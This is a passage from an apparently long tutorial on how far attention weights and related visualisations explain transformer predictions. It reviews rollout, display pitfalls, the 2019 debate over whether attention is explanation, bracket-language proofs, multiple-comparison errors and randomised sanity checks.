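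Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a six-layer transformer that predicted whether the next verb should be singular or plural, given beginnings like "the key to the cabinets". They replaced each token in turn with an "unknown" marker and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. In the last layer, the rank correlation between this change and the averaged weights was 0.29, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. Raw weights from the first layer did almost as well, at 0.69, probably because information from different positions has not yet mixed there. On a sentiment model based on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the last-layer correlations of all three methods with a gradient-based measure of importance were only between 0.09 and 0.14.

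Rollout includes the mixing but leaves out most of what happens to the vectors. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (Biccari, Huang and Zuazua, 2026) lists the value and output matrices, normalisation and the feed-forward networks as omissions. Without the value matrices, rollout counts a weight of 0.8 on a sink as real information, a mistake that the norm corrects. Rollout also assumes an equal split between old and new information, but a layer's update may be much larger or smaller than the hidden state it is added to. Nor does rollout depend on which output is being explained, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out for image classifiers. For "The keys to the cabinet", it would give the same map for "are" as for "is".

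Adding layers also skews rollout towards the first token in models that process text from left to right. If the example had 22 more layers with the same weights as the second, rollout would put about 94% on the first token, even though each of those layers gives it a weight of only 0.2. This happens because information can move from the first position to the second but not back. Abnar and Zuidema used only models in which tokens can attend in both directions. They warned that in other models both methods would favour early tokens unless users first adjusted for how many tokens each position can attend to.

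Even when tokens can attend in both directions, the rows of a rollout table can become nearly identical, so that every position seems to draw on the same tokens in the same proportions. Biccari and colleagues studied transformers that predict a person's age from blood chemistry, with one token for each measurement, and found that the rows became more alike in deeper layers. They stress that multiplying such tables can produce this convergence by itself, so it is not evidence of learning.

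### Choices made in the display

Some display settings, commonly averaging across heads, change what a visualisation shows. If one head gives two tokens weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the average is 0.5 and 0.5, which hides each head's strong preference. Averaging also counts every head equally, however little it contributes. If the heads' weights on the first token and "keys" are (0.98, 0.02) and (0.1, 0.9), the average is (0.54, 0.46). The first token gets the higher average, although the first head may contribute almost nothing. Kobayashi and colleagues avoid this by adding the heads' contribution vectors for each token and then measuring the length of the sum.

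Colour scales can make a weak pattern look strong. If each panel in a grid of attention heads uses its darkest shade for its own largest weight, a head whose largest weight is 0.05 looks as strong as one whose largest weight is 0.9. On a shared scale, the weak head would look almost blank, which is accurate but hides any pattern in it. Vig and Belinkov used a different scale for each part of speech in their heatmaps, and noted this in the captions. Readers can therefore compare heads within one heatmap, but not shades between the heatmaps for nouns and verbs.

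Line drawings also hide small weights. Clark and colleagues mention that some lines in their figures are too faint to see. Those weights may still add up to a large total. If a head gives 0.3 to one noun and 0.01 to each of 70 other tokens, the picture may show a single clear line while 70% of the attention is invisible.

Researchers often leave out sinks, with good reason, because a figure that includes the separators may show little else. Clark and colleagues hid the separators in one panel for clarity. They also ignored separators when scoring heads on grammar, and found that this made no significant difference for most heads. Vig and Belinkov excluded the first token from their analysis. To measure how widely the remaining attention was spread, they rescaled the other weights to add up to 1, as AttentionViz does. But they skipped tokens with more than 90% of their attention on the first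 token, so that rescaling would not inflate tiny remainders.

*A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review of research on BERT, argues that conclusions based only on attention between words are unwarranted if attention to special tokens matters when the model runs. The norms suggest that hiding BERT's separators loses little, but the same filter can fail on another model. Diffusion language models fill in a text over several steps, and according to *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026), their sinks can appear, move or vanish between steps. Hiding the first token would therefore often hide the wrong one.

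A published attention figure should therefore state:

- the layer and head, or how the figure combines several of them
- whether it shows raw weights, norms, rollout or flow, and the gate values if the model has gates
- the colour or line scale, and whether all panels share it
- the smallest weight that remains visible
- any tokens it leaves out, and whether it rescales the remaining weights
- for generated text, whether each row's label is the token just read or the one about to be written

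## Whether attention weights explain a prediction

An accurate picture of attention may still fail to explain a prediction. Suppose a model judges a film review to be negative and gives "waste" far more weight than any other word. Most people would infer that the model called the review negative because of "waste". Three papers tested this kind of inference in 2019 and reached different conclusions.

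They used classifiers much simpler than a transformer language model. In most of them, a recurrent network reads the text in both directions and produces a hidden state for each word. An attention layer gives each hidden state a weight, and the output layer makes its prediction from the weighted average. With two possible labels, the probability of one of them is

p = σ(α₁s₁ + α₂s₂ + … + αₙsₙ)

Here αₜ is the attention weight on word t, sₜ is the score that the output layer would give that word's hidden state alone, and σ turns any number into a probability. The weights feed into the prediction without passing through further layers, so if attention weights explain any model's predictions, they should explain this one's.

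### Different weights, same prediction

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of which words matter, and changing them should change the prediction. They tested this on tasks including judging sentiment, sorting news, finding diagnoses in hospital records and answering questions.

Their other two measures were the gradient and leave-one-out. The gradient is how quickly the output changes when a word's input changes slightly and the attention weights stay fixed. For leave-one-out, they deleted a word, ran the model again and recorded how much the output changed. To compare two rankings of the words, they used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the rankings order every pair of words the same way and 0 if they agree on only half the pairs. A τ of 0.4 means agreement on 70% of pairs.

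The table shows the average τ between attention and these measures on four of the datasets. Cells with two figures give one for each label.

| Task | LSTM, gradients | LSTM, leave-one-out | Averaging model, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences (SST) | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.34, 0.33 | 0.69, 0.69 |
| Baseball or hockey (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.05, 0.14 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.44, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 |
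| Questions that need two facts (bAbI 2) | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

The averaging model processes each word separately, so its hidden state at "waste" depends only on that word, whereas an LSTM's can depend on the whole review.

Flaws in the measures could explain the LSTM's low figures. Leave-one-out misses an important word if another word provides the same evidence, and a long text contains many unimportant words whose ranking is mostly noise. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that their measures were not a gold standard and that noise could lower τ. But gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other much better than either agreed with the LSTM's attention, by more than 0.2 on average. Noise should also have lowered that agreement and the figures for the averaging model.

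Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights directly, leaving the hidden states as they were. In one film review, the LSTM's attention highlighted "waste", and the model gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. They shuffled the weights among the words 100 times, and the median change in the output was 0.006. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the original ones while keeping the output within 0.01 of its original value. For this review, those weights highlighted "was" instead. Such alternatives existed for many texts in every dataset, including texts where the original weights were concentrated on one word.

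The formula for p shows how this can happen. Suppose an LSTM has spread its evidence over the whole review, so that the score s is −4.5 at "waste", −4.6 at "movie" and −4.7 at "was". With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the probability of a positive review is 0.011. Swapping the weights on "waste" and "was" lowers it only to 0.009. In a model that processes words separately, the scores might be −6 at "waste" and 0 at the other two words. The same swap would then raise the probability from 0.008 to 0.35.

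The diabetes records were a partial exception. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output a lot, and the search found only alternative weights fairly similar to the originals. Jain and Wallace suggested that a few words in these records are strong evidence of diabetes, so moving weight away from them changes the prediction sharply. Records without diabetes have no such words, and their weights could vary widely.

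### Removing weights until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether attention weights identify the hidden states that matter most to the rest of the model. This is an easier test than whether the weights identify the important words in the original text. Serrano and Smith set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and ran the output layer again. Their classifiers assigned topics to questions or star ratings to reviews, with five or ten possible labels.

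The main model, a hierarchical attention network, combines words into sentence vectors and then attends to the sentences. For each text, Serrano and Smith tested removing the sentence with the highest weight and, separately, removing one chosen at random. In 8% to 12% of texts across the four datasets, removing the top sentence changed the label but removing the random one did not. The reverse was much rarer, so the weights carry some information. But in 84% to 90% of texts, neither removal changed the label, although these models usually attend to ten sentences or fewer.

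Sentences in a document may repeat the same evidence. If three sentences in a question mention football, the question is still clearly about sport after one of them is removed. So Serrano and Smith also removed sentences one after another, starting with the one with the highest weight, until the predicted label changed. If the weights rank importance well, the label should change after few removals.

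The following invented example shows why it might take many. A positive total means that the model chooses "positive":

| Sentence | Weight | Score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.15 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 0.40 |
| D | 0.1 | −1 | −0.10 |

The total is 0.25. Removing A leaves 0.15, and removing B as well raises it to 0.30. The total becomes negative only after C goes too. Someone following the attention weights needs three removals, but removing C alone would have been enough. (Rescaling the remaining weights doesn't affect the sign.)

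Serrano and Smith compared attention with a ranking by gradient, which measures how quickly the model's confidence in its decision changes with each weight. In the example, the gradients are proportional to the scores, so this ranking removes C first. In every model with a recurrent or convolutional encoder, the texts for which the gradient ranking needed fewer removals to change the decision outnumbered those for which attention needed fewer by at least 1.6 to 1. Ranking by the gradient multiplied by the weight often did slightly better than ranking by the gradient alone. None of these rankings is guaranteed to find the smallest set of weights whose removal changes the decision, so the comparison shows only that there is often a smaller set than the one found by attention.

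They also varied how much context each hidden state could include. With recurrent encoders, models that attended to hundreds of individual words often kept their label until a large share of the weights had been removed. With convolutional encoders, which combine each word with only its near neighbours, the label changed much sooner. With no encoder, it changed even sooner, and attention ranked the words about as well as gradients did, or better. Attention is a better guide to the words when the hidden states haven't mixed them, which fits the contrast between Jain and Wallace's LSTM and their averaging model.

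### Wiegreffe and Pinter's four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's comparison with gradients and leave-one-out but objected to their experiments with alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had treated the weights as numbers they could set freely, although in the trained model another part of the network computes them. They had also searched for alternative weights separately for each text, so they never produced a model that would assign those weights itself.

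It also had an easy task. An average review in the IMDb dataset has 179 tokens and the prediction is a single number, so many sets of weights will produce the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that the existence of another set doesn't discredit the one the model computed. They wrote that people use attention as one explanation, not the only one.

They proposed four tests and ran them on LSTM classifiers for Jain and Wallace's two-label tasks. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. A perfect score is 1.

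#### Uniform weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter's simplest test was to give every word the same weight and retrain the model. If the model did just as well, the task didn't need attention. The score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes, from 0.938 to 0.899 on a task about types of anaemia, and from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDb. It fell by only 0.004 and 0.008 on the two news tasks, and by 0.009 on SST. Wiegreffe and Pinter kept SST as a borderline case but dropped both news tasks from the later tests, writing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". One of the dropped tasks was the baseball and hockey task, where Jain and Wallace had found some of their lowest correlations.

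#### Different random starts

They then trained eight models that differed only in their random starting weights, to see how much attention varies when no one is trying to change it. It varied surprisingly little on SST but a lot on diabetes records with a negative label. The very different attention weights that Jain and Wallace had found for those records were therefore less remarkable than they seemed.

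This test supports both sides. It gives a baseline, which Jain and Wallace lacked, for judging an alternative set of weights. But it also shows that ordinary training can produce quite different attention for the same texts, even when nobody searches for alternative weights.

#### Frozen weights in a simpler model

The third test asked whether the LSTM's weights would help a model that could not see context. Wiegreffe and Pinter replaced the LSTM with a small network that processes each word separately, and combined its outputs using weights that they had fixed in advance. They compared uniform weights, weights that the small network learned for itself, weights from the original LSTM, and weights from the models trained for their fourth test:

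| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the small network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The small network performed better with the LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself on all four tasks, though only slightly on SST. The LSTM's weights therefore carry information that is useful outside the LSTM, which would be hard to explain if they were arbitrary.

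Attention weights can carry useful information, however, without showing which tokens were important. The LSTM computed the weights after reading the whole text, so their pattern could reveal something about the label. Bai, Liang and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* by letting a model attend only to the first five tokens of each IMDb review and to four meaningless tokens, A, B, C and D, which were the same in every review. In one version, A received 68.0% of the attention in positive reviews and 0.1% in negative ones, where B, C and D together received about 93%. The model was using its attention weights to pass on the label, and a heatmap would have highlighted tokens with no bearing on the film.

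Bai and colleagues designed this set-up to expose the effect, and reported results for the training texts. Their result doesn't show that the LSTM's weights in the third test worked this way, but it means that a good score on that test is evidence that the weights are useful, not necessarily that they are faithful.

#### Training a model to attend differently

For the last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete models to match the original's predictions while distributing their attention differently. Each model had to work on the whole dataset, unlike the search, which was run separately for each text. They measured the difference in attention with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the weights are identical and about 0.69 when they fall on entirely different words.

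They succeeded on all four tasks. With an average divergence above 0.4, the best models scored within 0.01 of the originals, and their predicted probabilities differed by 0.014 to 0.036 on average. Someone could therefore train a model whose attention misleads people who look at it. On SST, the divergence could rise almost to its maximum with hardly any loss of accuracy. On the other tasks, larger divergences reduced accuracy more than expected from Jain and Wallace's search.

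The small network did very badly with weights from such models (last row of the table), except on anaemia, where the attention was closer to the original's and most texts had the same label. The diabetes result is hard to interpret, because the model that supplied the weights had itself fallen to 0.690. The IMDb result is easier to interpret, because the model there still scored 0.905. The small network scored only 0.700 with its weights, well below the 0.863 it scored with uniform weights.

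This is good evidence that normal training tends to put weight on informative words, at least on IMDb. But two models with nearly identical predictions can differ greatly in how much weight they put on those words, so a model's accuracy doesn't guarantee that its heatmap highlights the right ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that anyone looking for the one true explanation in attention weights should be cautious.

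### Solving brackets without an attention pattern that looks right

Nobody knows what the correct attention pattern for a film review would be, but there is an obvious candidate for strings of matching brackets, like those used to test LSTMVis. In a valid string, such as "[()]" but not "([)]", each closing bracket matches the last opening bracket that is still unmatched. A program can check this with a stack, a list to which it adds each opening bracket and from which it removes the latest one when its partner arrives. A transformer could do the same job by attending to the last unmatched opening bracket, and earlier researchers had found attention heads with this pattern.

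Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, proved that a transformer doesn't need a stack-like attention pattern to process nested brackets. By "myopic" they mean methods that examine one component at a time, such as a single attention pattern. In the two-layer transformers they studied, the first layer records only each bracket's type and depth. The second layer can then predict optimally on strings of any length if its attention meets a "balance condition".

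The condition is that all later closing brackets give the two members of any given matching pair weights in the same ratio, whether those weights are large or small. The value vectors can then be chosen so that the pair cancels out. For example, suppose the opening bracket always gets twice the weight of its partner. If their values are 1 and −2, weights of 0.2 and 0.1 contribute 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, and weights of 0.04 and 0.02 also contribute 0. But if some later bracket gave them 0.1 each, −0.1 would be left over.

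Wen and colleagues show that the condition is necessary by inserting extra pairs. Take a string in which "[" is still open, and insert "()" somewhere before the end. The correct prediction is the same as before, because a completed pair has no effect on which brackets can follow. Now insert the pair a thousand times. If each copy left even a small remainder, the remainders would add up and swamp the contribution from "[". After the layer rescaled its output, the result would be almost the same whichever type of bracket was still open, and the model could not predict the right closing bracket. A model that predicts optimally at every length must therefore leave no remainder. (The proof assumes that every bracket's value vector contributes something to begin with.)

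Uniform attention meets the condition, because the ratio is always 1. In "[()", if "(" and ")" have opposite value vectors and all three brackets get the same weight, the inner pair cancels out and only "[" contributes to the output. Its depth and type are enough for the feed-forward network to determine what can come next. A heatmap would show three equally dark cells, with no sign that the model had tracked the nesting correctly. Measuring norms wouldn't help either, because norms don't reveal this kind of cancellation.

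The proof shows that such solutions exist but doesn't establish whether training finds them. Wen and colleagues therefore trained small transformers with one head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 brackets. All predicted the final closing bracket correctly at least 97% of the time on strings like those in training. Their attention patterns varied with the random start, the learning rate and the way the model represented its input, and most didn't look like a stack. When the researchers forced models to use uniform attention, accuracy exceeded 99%.

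To measure the variation, Wen and colleagues compared models trained from 40 random starts on a string of 16 brackets, adding up the squared differences between their attention tables. The total averaged 2.20 for models with information about position and 2.27 for models without it. Pairs of random tables averaged 2.85, so models that did the same task almost perfectly differed nearly as much as random tables do. But when the first layer was fixed to supply only bracket type and depth, in one particular format, the average fell to 0.24. How much attention varies therefore depends heavily on the rest of the model.

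An attention pattern that looks meaningful can also mislead. Wen and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to copy strings of brackets, and its head appeared to attend only to closing brackets. Copying requires no information about where pairs end, and a transformer can do it without attention because each position's hidden state already contains its own token. A viewer might still conclude from the pattern that the head was tracking where pairs end.

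None of this rules out explaining a transformer by analysing the whole network. The balance condition is an explanation of that kind, since it combines attention scores with value vectors and what the output requires. It also proved useful on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, where ordinary training gave much worse results. Models closer to balance did better on these strings, and training that encouraged balance improved the results further. Wen and colleagues also write that their results don't contradict research into how the parts of a particular model work together, and that interpretable attention patterns can still occur.

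### Which question each result answers

Much of the disagreement comes from asking different questions about the same heatmap. When a heatmap of the film review highlights "waste", one question is whether the model computed those weights and used them in its average. It did, and finding alternative weights doesn't change that. In this sense, Wiegreffe and Pinter are right to call attention a partial view of the model's workings.

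Jain and Wallace showed that different attention weights could often have produced the same prediction for individual texts. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed this for complete models, and Wen and colleagues proved it for models that process brackets. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that the model attended to "waste", but these results don't show that it attended to something else.

Whether people can cite "waste" as the reason for the prediction depends partly on why other attention weights would have produced the same prediction. The reviewer also mentions thinking about leaving the theatre. If either complaint would have been enough on its own, "waste" is a real reason but not the only one, and Jain and Wallace accepted that a model might have several. But if the LSTM has copied the evidence into every hidden state, the weight on "waste" is little evidence of which word supplied it.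 The heatmap looks the same in both cases. Deleting only "waste", then only the other complaint, then both, would help to distinguish them.

Whether attention weights explain a prediction also depends on what the explanation is for. If it only has to be plausible to people, it doesn't matter that different weights could give the same prediction, and the right test is to ask people, which Jain and Wallace did not do. If it has to be faithful to how the model made the prediction, as Jain and Wallace intended, a high weight is a reason to investigate a word, but the evidence has to come from changing the input or the model and measuring the effect.

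### From recurrent classifiers to language models

The 2019 results are weak evidence about current language models. Most of the classifiers had a single attention layer, or one whose output went straight to the final prediction, and that layer produced one set of weights per text. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, each with its own weights. Changing the weights in an early layer also changes the hidden states that later layers use to compute their own weights, so a developer cannot swap in new weights and expect the rest of the calculation to stay the same.

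The tests also don't transfer easily to language models. Serrano and Smith pointed out that they had not examined multi-head attention or self-attention, and that checking whether the decision changes is too crude a test for a language model. With tens of thousands of possible next tokens, almost any change might alter the top one. Jain and Wallace also left out models that generate text. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) note that the dispute mostly concerned classifiers, and they extended it to language models by shifting the attention weights.

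The reason for the poor results does apply to transformers. Attention weights picked out the wrong words mainly when the hidden states had already mixed information from different words, and each transformer layer mixes it again. Wen and colleagues' proof also concerns transformers directly, although the models were tiny and the language was artificial.

In *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) tested explanations of larger transformers, BERT models trained to classify sentiment and news. They removed the words that each method ranked highest, or kept only those words, and measured the effect on the prediction. Rankings from attention alone did notably worse than those from gradients or from repeatedly masking parts of the input. But combining the attention from BERT's classification token with gradients,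 which measure its effect on the output, worked about as well as SHAP, a widely used masking method. Serrano and Smith similarly found that the product of weight and gradient often gave the best ranking.

Removing a word such as "waste" from a language model's input can change the output either because the word's content is gone or because the model now distributes its attention differently. Researchers in the dispute largely overlooked this problem. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, separate the two effects for Llama 3.1 and Mistral by running each test twice, once with the original attention weights fixed and once letting the model recompute them. Jain and Wallace had kept attention fixed when computing gradients but not in their leave-one-out tests.

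Huang and Chan also correct an unfair advantage in an earlier test, which treated each word's importance score as the probability of keeping it. A method that gives every word a score of 0.9 keeps about 90% of the text, so it preserves the prediction better than a method whose scores average 0.3, even though identical scores can't show which words matter. They adjust the scores so that every method keeps the same share of words on average. With this correction, no method was consistently best at finding words that were sufficient for the prediction, so doubts about attention are not a reason to assume that other methods are reliable.

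Some researchers responded to the dispute by trying to make attention more faithful. *Order in the Court*, a 2021 comparison of explanation methods, lists their attempts, such as sparser weights and extra training objectives. It also cites Bastings and Filippova, who ask why it matters whether attention is faithful when other methods exist specifically to measure which inputs matter. This is a strong objection to using attention to explain one prediction, but it has less force when the goal is to learn how a head moves information, since a ranking of input words doesn't describe that. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) cites the argument that whether attention explains a prediction depends heavily on the task.

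Whether attention weights explain a prediction also depends on the model's design. Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*, still use them as explanations in a system that predicts which laws apply to a court case. For each law, the system highlights the sentences with the most weight, so a lawyer could see which part of the case suggested forgery, for example. It encodes each sentence separately before attention combines them, so the weight on a sentence applies only to information from that sentence. This removes the main problem with the recurrent classifiers. A sentence with a high weight could still have little effect on the prediction, so Pawar and colleagues also check whether removing the top sentences changes it.

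## Checking that a pattern is not an accident

BERT has 144 attention heads, so scanning all of them on one sentence amounts to 144 trials. Suppose none of the heads has anything to do with grammar, but each has a 5% chance of producing lines that look meaningful on that sentence. On average, 144 × 0.05 = 7.2 heads would look meaningful, and the chance of finding at least one is over 99.9%. A user who finds a head that seems to link verbs to their subjects therefore has very little evidence so far that the head tracks grammar.

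Requiring the same head to succeed on more sentences reduces the expected number to 0.36 with two sentences and to 144 × 0.05³ = 0.018 with three. These figures assume that the trials are independent, but success on one sentence often makes success on the next more likely. Clark and colleagues found that some BERT heads attend to a fixed offset, such as the previous word. A head like this can succeed on many sentences for the same trivial reason. If a head that passes once has an 80% chance of passing each later sentence, the expected number after three sentences is 144 × 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 4.6. The sentences therefore need to differ in length and word order as well as in their words.

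Clark and colleagues found that heads in the same layer tend to behave alike. This doesn't change the expected number of accidental patterns, but it means they tend to occur in groups, so the same pattern in four heads of one layer may be a single accident.

Nobody knows the true figure for the 5% in this example, partly because users rarely decide beforehand what would count as meaningful. A line from a pronoun to a name could count, as could one from a verb to its object or between two brackets. Pu and Kay (2018), in *The garden of forking paths in visualization*, discuss this problem for charts in general and repeat the statistician John Tukey's warning that treating exploratory findings as confirmed is "destructively foolish". When Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, had people explore data with a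 visualisation tool, over 60% of the participants' insights were false. Sarma (2024) notes that the data were synthetic and the instructions were to report "any reliable observations".

One way to allow for the number of things someone has looked at is to demand stronger evidence. Suppose each head has to pick the subject from two nouns in each of 20 sentences. A head that picks at random has a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right, so a score of 15 would normally be convincing. But if 144 heads all pick at random, about three will score that well. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests, here 144, which gives 0.035%. A head then needs 18 correct answers.

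The other way is to choose the best head on the first 20 sentences and test only that head on 20 new ones, where 15 correct answers are enough. Zgraggen and colleagues found that the first approach could work about as well as the second if it accounted for every comparison people had made by eye, including those that had led to nothing. BertViz users click through dozens of heads without keeping count, so testing on new sentences is usually more practical.

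Testing a pattern on new sentences protects against luck, but a head that just attends to the previous word will pass that test too, so a baseline is needed as well. Htut, Phang and Bordia (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, compared the heads of BERT and RoBERTa with simple rules on text annotated with grammatical relations. For some relations, a head did significantly better than the baselines, but no head did significantly better than a trivial baseline at recovering the structure of whole sentences. The study therefore supports the claim that some heads track a particular relation, but not that any of them parses whole sentences.

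### One unit, three meanings

An interpretation can fit every example from one dataset and fail on another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for units with clear meanings by reading the sentences on which each unit had its highest values. They found such meanings in a pilot with one dataset, but many of them disappeared when they tried another.

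They then used 624,712 texts from four corpora: 164,246 questions from the website Quora, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 texts from a random sample of Wikipedia, and 198,085 sentences from novels. BERT adds a marker to the start of each text, and the researchers used the marker's 768-unit hidden state in the last layer to represent the whole text.

Unit 221 is the main example. Its top Quora questions ask what a song means, for instance "Angel" by Eric Clapton. Its top passages from the question-answering dataset begin with a date and report an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In its top sentences from novels, characters take things out of a coat, a pocket or a briefcase. Anyone who had only one of these corpora would have found a convincing label for the unit, and the other two would probably have surprised them.

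To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues collected the ten top-scoring sentences for each of a random selection of units and for random directions. A sentence's score along a random direction is the dot product of its hidden state with a fixed random vector, so it mixes all 768 units. They also drew sets of ten sentences at random. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which corpus it came from but not whether its sentences were top-scoring or random.

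| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed | Sentences fitting the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% | 6.8 |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% | 6.9 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% | 5.1 |

The last column gives the average for sets with a pattern. The researchers also counted the different patterns each unit showed across the four corpora, after merging those with the same meaning, and found an average of 2.5 per unit.

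*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that the paper gives no confidence intervals. For samples of this size, a standard 95% interval is about 61% to 91% for units and 66% to 91% for random directions, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between them. The interval for random sentences, 5% to 31%, is far below both. The patterns were real properties of the top sentences, but finding one did not show that a unit was special.

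Bolukbasi and colleagues give three explanations. The first is that each corpus covers only a narrow range of possible sentences, and the four corpora lie in different regions of BERT's hidden-state space. A simple linear classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy. The top novel sentences for unit 221 are the ones that lie furthest in one direction, and they need not resemble the Quora questions that lie furthest in that direction.

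This doesn't explain why a pattern appears within a corpus. The second explanation is that BERT gives similar sentences similar hidden states. If one question about a song lies far out in some direction, other questions about songs probably lie near it, so several of them reach the top ten together. They form a cluster, but moving in that direction from elsewhere in the space does not lead to more and more questions about songs.

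To test this, the researchers compared the top sentences' similarity to each other with their similarity to their nearest neighbours. The two overlapped more for directions with a pattern (an average score of 0.026) than for those without (0.010). The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't show how much of the illusion is caused by clusters. The researchers acknowledge that a cluster could also lie along a direction that has a consistent meaning.

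Some sentences are also so unusual that they rank near the top for many units. One Quora question about a Dr. Dre lyric was in the top ten for 56 units, and the most distant 1% of Quora questions filled 48% of all top-ten places. Two units that appear to have the same meaning may therefore have little in common beyond a few unusual sentences. But the illusion persisted when the researchers left out the most distant 1% or even 10%.

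Their third explanation is that people see patterns too readily. One annotator reported 23 patterns in 40 sets, while another reported 40 in 25.

The paper also gives evidence that some directions keep their meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted all the sentences in a corpus by a unit's value, divided them into five equal groups and counted how often a given word occurred in each. Five different counts can be arranged in 120 orders, and only two of them rise or fall throughout, so chance would produce a steady rise or fall about 1.7% of the time. In single corpora it happened for 23% to 30% of the pairs of units and words. It happened in all four corpora for 1.9% of pairs, far more than chance would produce. Many of the words were common, such as "can", "is" and "was", and a person reading only the top ten sentences, about songs, would hardly notice them.

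The experiment covers one model, one layer and one hidden state per text, apart from an informal look at two earlier layers. Reading top examples is still widely used, though, including on feature dashboards. Using LSTMVis is better than relying on a single example because it searches a corpus for matches, but it too shows only the top matches from one corpus.

A result that holds on a different corpus may still support only part of a claim. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) re-examined reports that a small set of units in a language model indicates when the model is making something up. The detection worked again in two models, Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, and on several question datasets. But the choice of units was not unique, so the evidence that these units can detect hallucinations is much stronger than the evidence that they are "the hallucination units".

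### Repeating the analysis on a random network

Bolukbasi and colleagues took their random directions from a trained BERT, so their experiment tested whether individual units were special, but not whether the patterns had anything to do with training. A randomised control tests this by repeating the analysis on a network with the same architecture but random weights. If the results look the same, they can't be evidence of something the model learned.

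The best-known check of this kind comes from research on images. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested methods for drawing saliency maps, which shade the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to a classifier. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and redrew the map at each stage. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network to memorise them. This network got over 95% of its training pictures right but could only guess on new ones. If the maps reflected what a network had learned about the real categories, its maps should have looked different from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

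Two of the methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same maps whatever happened to the weights. Plain gradients and a method called GradCAM passed both tests. In maps from another group of methods, which multiply the gradient by the input, a bird's outline remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, and the ranking of pixels by strength stayed similar. But the signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the category, became unrelated to the original ones almost at once. Multiplying by the input leaves an imprint of the picture in the map, which a viewer can easily mistake for the network's reasoning. Adebayo and colleagues made the same point with an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a network. Its output looked much like some of the maps.

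A method can fail a control because of the inputs used in the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed this with pictures. If a photograph contains one large object, a map from almost any network will tend to highlight it. The paper instead used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided Backpropagation now passed, because its maps highlighted the right object for each network and differed from those for a random network. The same problem can arise with text. "The keys are" contains only one noun, so a head that tracks subjects would look the same as one that attends to any noun, and a control using that text could not distinguish a good method from a bad one.

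Passing this test is also only weak evidence that a map is accurate, because a map can change when the weights change and still describe them wrongly.

### What a dead salmon and a random BERT have in common

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested many small regions of its brain without correcting for their number, and some seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes a similar demonstration with a language model. The paper ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT with random weights and averaged the hidden states of each sentence's tokens. For each layer, it looked for principal components whose values correlated with whether the review was positive. Several correlations passed the usual 5% significance threshold. A simple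 classifier trained on the averaged states also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

The two results look alike but need different remedies. The correlations have the same multiple-comparisons problem as the salmon study. If the grid of layers and components had 240 cells, about 12 would pass the threshold by chance, and a Bonferroni correction would remove nearly all of them. The paper deliberately omits the correction and states that these weak correlations would not be expected to survive it.

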